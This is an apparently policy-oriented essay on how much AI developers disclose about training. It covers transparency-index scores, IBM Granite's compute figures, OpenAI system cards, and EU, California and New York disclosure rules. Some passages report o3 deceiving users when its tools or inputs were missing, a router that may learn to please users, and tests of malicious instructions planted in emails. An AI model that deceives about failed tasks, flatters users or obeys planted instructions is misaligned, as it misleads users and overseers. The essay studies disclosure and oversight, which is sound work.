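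Anthropic earned only three points for disclosing what went into its model, all for describing its data sources. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, it had listed public web pages, third-party data, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and text it generated itself. OpenAI earned no points for a similar but vaguer sentence.

### What IBM published, and what its numbers show

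Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains more information about training than most commercial developers publish. Its figures are for Granite 3.0 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights.

| Item | IBM's answer |
|---|---|
| Training text | 12 trillion tokens |
| Compute, final run | 5.66 × 10²³ operations |
| Compute, whole Granite 3.0 family with experiments | 5.30 × 10²⁴ operations |
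| Chips | 768 H100s |
| Time | 120 days, 832,102 GPU-hours |
| Cost | $10 million, of which $2 million was the final pre-training run |

A reviewer can check these figures against each other, as with DeepSeek's. At six operations per weight per token, training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, within 2% of IBM's figure. IBM measured 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per GPU-hour, which is a plausible 19% of the chip's 16-bit peak. At IBM's assumed price of $2.25 per GPU-hour, the run cost $1.9 million, which is also consistent with the other figures.

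The 120-day training time doesn't match the 832,102 GPU-hours. Running 768 chips continuously for 120 days would have used 2.2 million GPU-hours, and at full use the run would have lasted only about 45 days. The 120 days may include pauses or periods when IBM used fewer chips. This doesn't suggest that IBM misled anyone, but the index gave full marks to both numbers without explaining the gap. Its scorers check whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is accurate.

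IBM also reported that 37% of its development compute went to experiments on the data mixture, 17% to tuning settings such as the learning rate, 16% each to pre-training and post-training, and 14% to everything else. More than half therefore went to choosing the training recipe, which gives a reviewer some idea of how many chances IBM had to fit that recipe to benchmarks.

Another useful answer lists the models that generated Granite's synthetic training text, including two of Mistral's Mixtral models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. A reviewer could test Granite for the known faults of those models.

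IBM disclosed much less about rewards in its answers. It wrote that in the reinforcement learning stage it aligned the model with human preferences to favour helpful, safe and high-quality responses, using PPO (a standard optimisation algorithm) and a method that picks the best of several answers. This was enough to earn IBM the point on the index. A similar sentence would have been true of GPT-4o both before and after OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal. The index has no indicator for the weights of different rewards, what the graders can see, how many checkpoints the developer tested or how many seeds it ran. It has one for the overlap between training data and test questions, but none of the 13 companies, including IBM, met it.

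A high score therefore indicates general openness, but a reviewer can't infer from it that the developer has disclosed the fact that matters for a particular test.

### The training section of OpenAI's system cards

System cards are the main public documents on the leading closed models, and their accounts of training hardly change from one model to the next. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) each have a "Model Data and Training" section that is nine sentences long, apart from a note about comparing test scores.

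| Subject of the sentence | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | The internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers | The same, with the new model's name |
| Filtering for quality and risk | One general sentence | Identical |
| Removing personal information | One general sentence | Identical |
| Screening out harmful content | Moderation API and safety classifiers, to help prevent its use | Safety classifiers, to help "prevent or reduce" its use |
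| Use of reinforcement learning | Names three reasoning models | Names none |
| Thinking before answering | One general sentence | Identical |
| Refining strategies and noticing mistakes | One general sentence | Identical |
| Following OpenAI's policies | One general sentence | Identical |
| Being more helpful and harder to misuse | One general sentence | Identical |

Six of the nine sentences match word for word in the training sections for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The description of data sources goes back at least to the o3 card from April 2025. Comparing the two sections reveals almost nothing about how the models' training differed, though OpenAI surely changed something in seven months. Neither section gives the model's size, the number of tokens, the optimiser, the compute, the chips, the length of the RL run, the graders or the stopping rule.

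More useful facts about training are scattered through the test results. The GPT-5 card's introduction also explains that the router, which decides which model answers a question, is continuously trained on signals that include users' preferences and whether they switch models. After the GPT-4o episode, a reviewer would want to know that. The risk is smaller because the router doesn't write the answers, but it could still learn to send people to whichever model pleases them.

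The chapter on deception describes another reward, which OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. OpenAI made the tasks impossible by, for example, disabling the model's tools or removing an image that the question was about. After this training, the model was deceptive much less often than o3 in similar tests.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
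| Deception when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deception when the image is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Deception in coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Correctly declining unanswerable questions (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests resemble the tasks OpenAI trained on. AbstentionBench, a public test of whether a model declines to answer when a question has no good answer, resembles those tasks less, and the improvement on it was much smaller. The comparison is rough because the tests use different measures, but a reviewer who knew about the reward would put more weight on the last row, much as IFBench is a better guide to Olmo than IFEval.

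OpenAI makes this kind of point itself in the GPT-5.4 card. It tested whether the model obeys malicious instructions planted in emails and other material it reads, and warned that the test cases came from the same data as the training cases, so the scores don't show how the model would handle new attacks. Reviewers need to know this about a test, and OpenAI told them in one sentence. The section on training may be the least informative part of a card about training, so anyone reviewing a model from its card should read the whole card.

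Cards also include results from outside evaluators, but the developer decides what appears. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it publishes excerpts it has agreed on with the evaluator and makes the final decision on what a system card includes.

OpenAI publishes more about models whose weights it releases. The *gpt-oss* card names the chips (H100s) and the software, and gives 2.1 million GPU-hours for the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. If the chips ran at 15–35% of their peak, that comes to between 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI evidently doesn't think such figures are always too dangerous or too valuable to publish.

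### What developers must document under European law

The European Union's AI Act requires much more than this, but mostly not in public. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI of the Act lists what it must contain. On training, the list includes:

- the design of the training process, with the methods, the key choices and the reasons for them
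- what the model is designed to optimise for
- the data, including where it came from and how the developer selected it
- the compute, the training time and the energy used

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, turns this list into a form, where developers give a general description of the training process in a few hundred words. The sample answer names the optimiser and describes next-word prediction followed by training on human preferences. A developer could honestly give that much detail without revealing what the reward model favours. A regulator that wanted to understand something like the GPT-4o update would have to ask follow-up questions, as METR did with Anthropic.

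The developer gives the file on request to the EU's AI Office, or to national authorities through that office, and they must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter document, which covers the data but not the compute or what the model optimises for. The public gets a summary of the training data. The AI Accountability Lab scores these summaries, including the one for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026), which was online by the day after the model's release in July 2026. The summary is about data, so a reader wouldn't learn from it how Anthropic rewarded the model.

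The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later, so the company should have a file with all the facts about training that the system card omits. Developers of models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, became possible on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can also demand access to the model, and a developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. Confidentiality prevents outsiders from seeing the files and normally from finding out who has had to hand one over, so it is hard for them to judge whether the rules are working.

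Developers of the strongest models have further duties. Under the Code's safety chapter, they send the AI Office, without being asked, a report on how they trained the model and how its training differed from that of their earlier models. Such a comparison would have been very useful to readers of OpenAI's cards.

Seven of the companies in the index had signed the whole Code by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney hadn't signed, but the Act still applies to any models they offer in the EU. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on the index than the rest, mostly for publishing more about how people may use their models. Wan and colleagues don't credit the Code with this, because it was too new. (Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped to write the Code.)

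Developers that sign the Code aren't necessarily open with the public. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of their documentation, but it doesn't oblige them to. Mistral, the only EU company in the index, signed every chapter yet published nothing that met any of the 34 indicators on data, compute and methods.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish more than the EU does, but almost nothing about training. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a report with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose how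 far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require any developer to disclose the training objective, the optimiser, the amount of compute or the hardware.

Developers may black out trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule would improve system cards, because a reader of the GPT-5.4 card can't tell which details about training OpenAI chose to withhold.

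SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would probably not penalize a developer that mistakenly assured reviewers that no grader saw its model's reasoning.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers agreed to amendments that bring it close to SB 53, with two main differences. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act doesn't require developers to publish their training methods either.

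| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method and objective | In the file | Not required | Not required |
| Compute and training time | In the file | Not required | Not required |
| Who sees the main documents | AI Office and national authorities | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with penalties since August | In force | Due in January 2027 |

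### Which models the compute thresholds cover

All three laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The California and New York laws start at 10²⁶ operations.

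By these measures, Granite 3.0 8B, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3 are all above the first EU threshold and below the second. Developers of openly licensed models in that range don't need the confidential file, but they must still publish a summary of the training data. The exemption is reasonable for a model like Olmo, whose developers have already published far more than the file would contain. It makes less sense for a developer that releases the weights but not the training procedure.

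The definition of training compute can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. The AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which DeepSeek's published totals for V3 almost certainly omit. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that uses a lot of compute to generate training text with an older model could therefore correctly report quite different totals to the EU and California.

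According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the American threshold, although Anthropic publishes system cards for them anyway. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to train increasingly capable models without reaching the threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Legislators could lower the threshold, but the law would then also cover many weaker models that were trained inefficiently.

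Outsiders also can't easily check whether a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Developers measure their own compute, and neither state makes them publish the result. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of four, as one for Claude apparently was, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. EU officials can check more easily because they can ask for the figure and the method behind it.

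### What counts as "appropriate" access for an evaluator

Unlike a regulator, an evaluator has no right to see the confidential file, but it can expect the "appropriate" access promised in the Code of Practice. The Code accepts three standards for this access: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues use three access levels to give each standard a concrete meaning.

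| Level | Access to the model | Information on training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1, best practice | Queries to the model, to checkpoints and to a version without safety training, and the raw chain of thought | Topics and sources left out, topics with dangerous uses left in, and subjects covered in fine-tuning |
| 2, state of the art | Also the probabilities of output tokens, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Nothing more |
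| 3, more innovative | Also the model's full internal activity, and fine-tuning with an objective the evaluator chooses | A detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer selected them |

Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at the third. The 20 days come from the Code, which treats that as long enough for most evaluations. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. If evaluations take longer, though, the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluators could end up with results for a version that nobody uses.

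The first level offers more access than it seems to. If developers gave evaluators checkpoints from various points in training, evaluators could look for the kind of change that OpenAI found between a late checkpoint of o3 and the released model. But "checkpoints" could also mean two or three versions that the developer picked.

Charnock and colleagues sort information about the model into four groups: training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own evaluations, and safety measures. None covers the training objective, the optimiser or the compute. They mention "post training details" when discussing the third level, but leave them out of their list of what an evaluator should receive. The safety measures include techniques for making the chain of thought faithful, which might prompt a developer to explain whether its graders could see the reasoning. An evaluator could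 get everything on the list for level 3 and still not know what the model's graders rewarded.

The omission is understandable, since the levels are for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. When evaluators test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, knowing whether it was trained on virology papers may matter more than knowing its reward. But they also have to decide whether a low score is genuine, and the reward matters a great deal for that. METR's checklist mostly addresses this problem.

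The Code has much the same gap. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories are to give evaluators, where appropriate, the model specification (a document on how the model should behave), the system prompt, the training data, the test sets and past results. The description of what the model optimises for goes instead in the file for the AI Office, so it may be read only by officials who never test the model. The simplest remedy would be to give evaluators the same pages on training, under the confidentiality agreement they have already signed. The AI Evaluator Forum's published standard already recommends giving evaluators relevant information about the training process.

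Companies are still some way from level 3. Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that had disclosed more about its training data than level 1 requires, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### Whether the reasons for secrecy hold up

Competition is the most common reason for withholding information, and OpenAI gave it for GPT-4. Wan and colleagues think companies may withhold compute figures because they see compute as a core advantage over their rivals. IBM's disclosures show that a company can publish its compute, costs and experiments and stay in business. But IBM's model is small, at less than 1% of California's threshold, and IBM sells mainly to businesses that want to know what they are buying. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* presents transparency as a guiding principle of Granite from the outset.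 The three highest scorers on the index all sell to businesses, so it is rather hard to accept one company's stated reason for not taking part, which was that such transparency doesn't suit enterprise-focused developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic plausibly have more to lose from disclosure. A rival could save months by learning which RL tasks were effective or how a new architecture works, and Apollo Research was right to worry about secrets that a single sentence could reveal. But a rival would gain very little from learning that no grader saw the chain of thought, that user ratings were part of the reward, or that a test shared its data with the training set. Competition is therefore a reason to withhold detailed training methods, but not these facts.

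A confidential file avoids most of the competitive harm. But Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry what they learn from one to another. Officials can also change jobs. Alternatively, developers can publish approximate information. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models let outsiders correct their estimates without revealing the compute of any particular model.

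Security justifies keeping some training details secret better than others. Someone who knew which prompts a developer had used to train refusals, or the thresholds of its filters, could look for ways around them. Even access to the model can reveal design details, because an evaluator who sees output token probabilities can work out part of the architecture. But it is hard to see how an attacker would use the number of GPU-hours or the name of the optimiser. IBM's approach to its training data is a fair model for sensitive material. It keeps the full data from the public, citing licences, but an outside auditor, Schellman, has had direct access to it for a certification.

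Developers also seem able to discuss security when they want to. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for not answering some of the index's questions, yet both described how they protect their model weights well enough to earn the point for that question.

OpenAI also cited safety as a reason for keeping GPT-4's details secret, presumably because publishing them would help more people build powerful models. This argument applies to architecture and methods, and it is stronger now than in 2023 because the models can do more harm. It doesn't apply to a confidential file unless the file leaks.

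Lawsuits partly explain why developers don't disclose more about their training data. Copyright holders have sued several developers, so a list of sources could become evidence against the company that publishes it, and Wan and colleagues expect this to discourage disclosure. IBM's contract with one data supplier, Webhose, forbids IBM to reveal what it pays, so IBM named the supplier and explained why it couldn't give the price. Neither the risk of a lawsuit nor a confidential price is a reason to withhold the training objective, the stopping rule or the amount of compute used.

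Lack of staff time is the weakest reason for the largest companies to withhold information about training. One company told the index's researchers that its team was too busy to write a report. The seven that did write one had four weeks, or up to six if they asked, and they included AI21 Labs and Writer, which are far smaller than Google. Developers that sell in the EU generally have to write most of this information down anyway. Sharing it with an evaluator then takes some redaction and someone to answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one member of staff as a contact, as companies in other industries do. Deeper access does take significant staff time, because engineers have to build secure systems and supervise the people who use them, but that doesn't justify reusing the same nine sentences about training in card after card.
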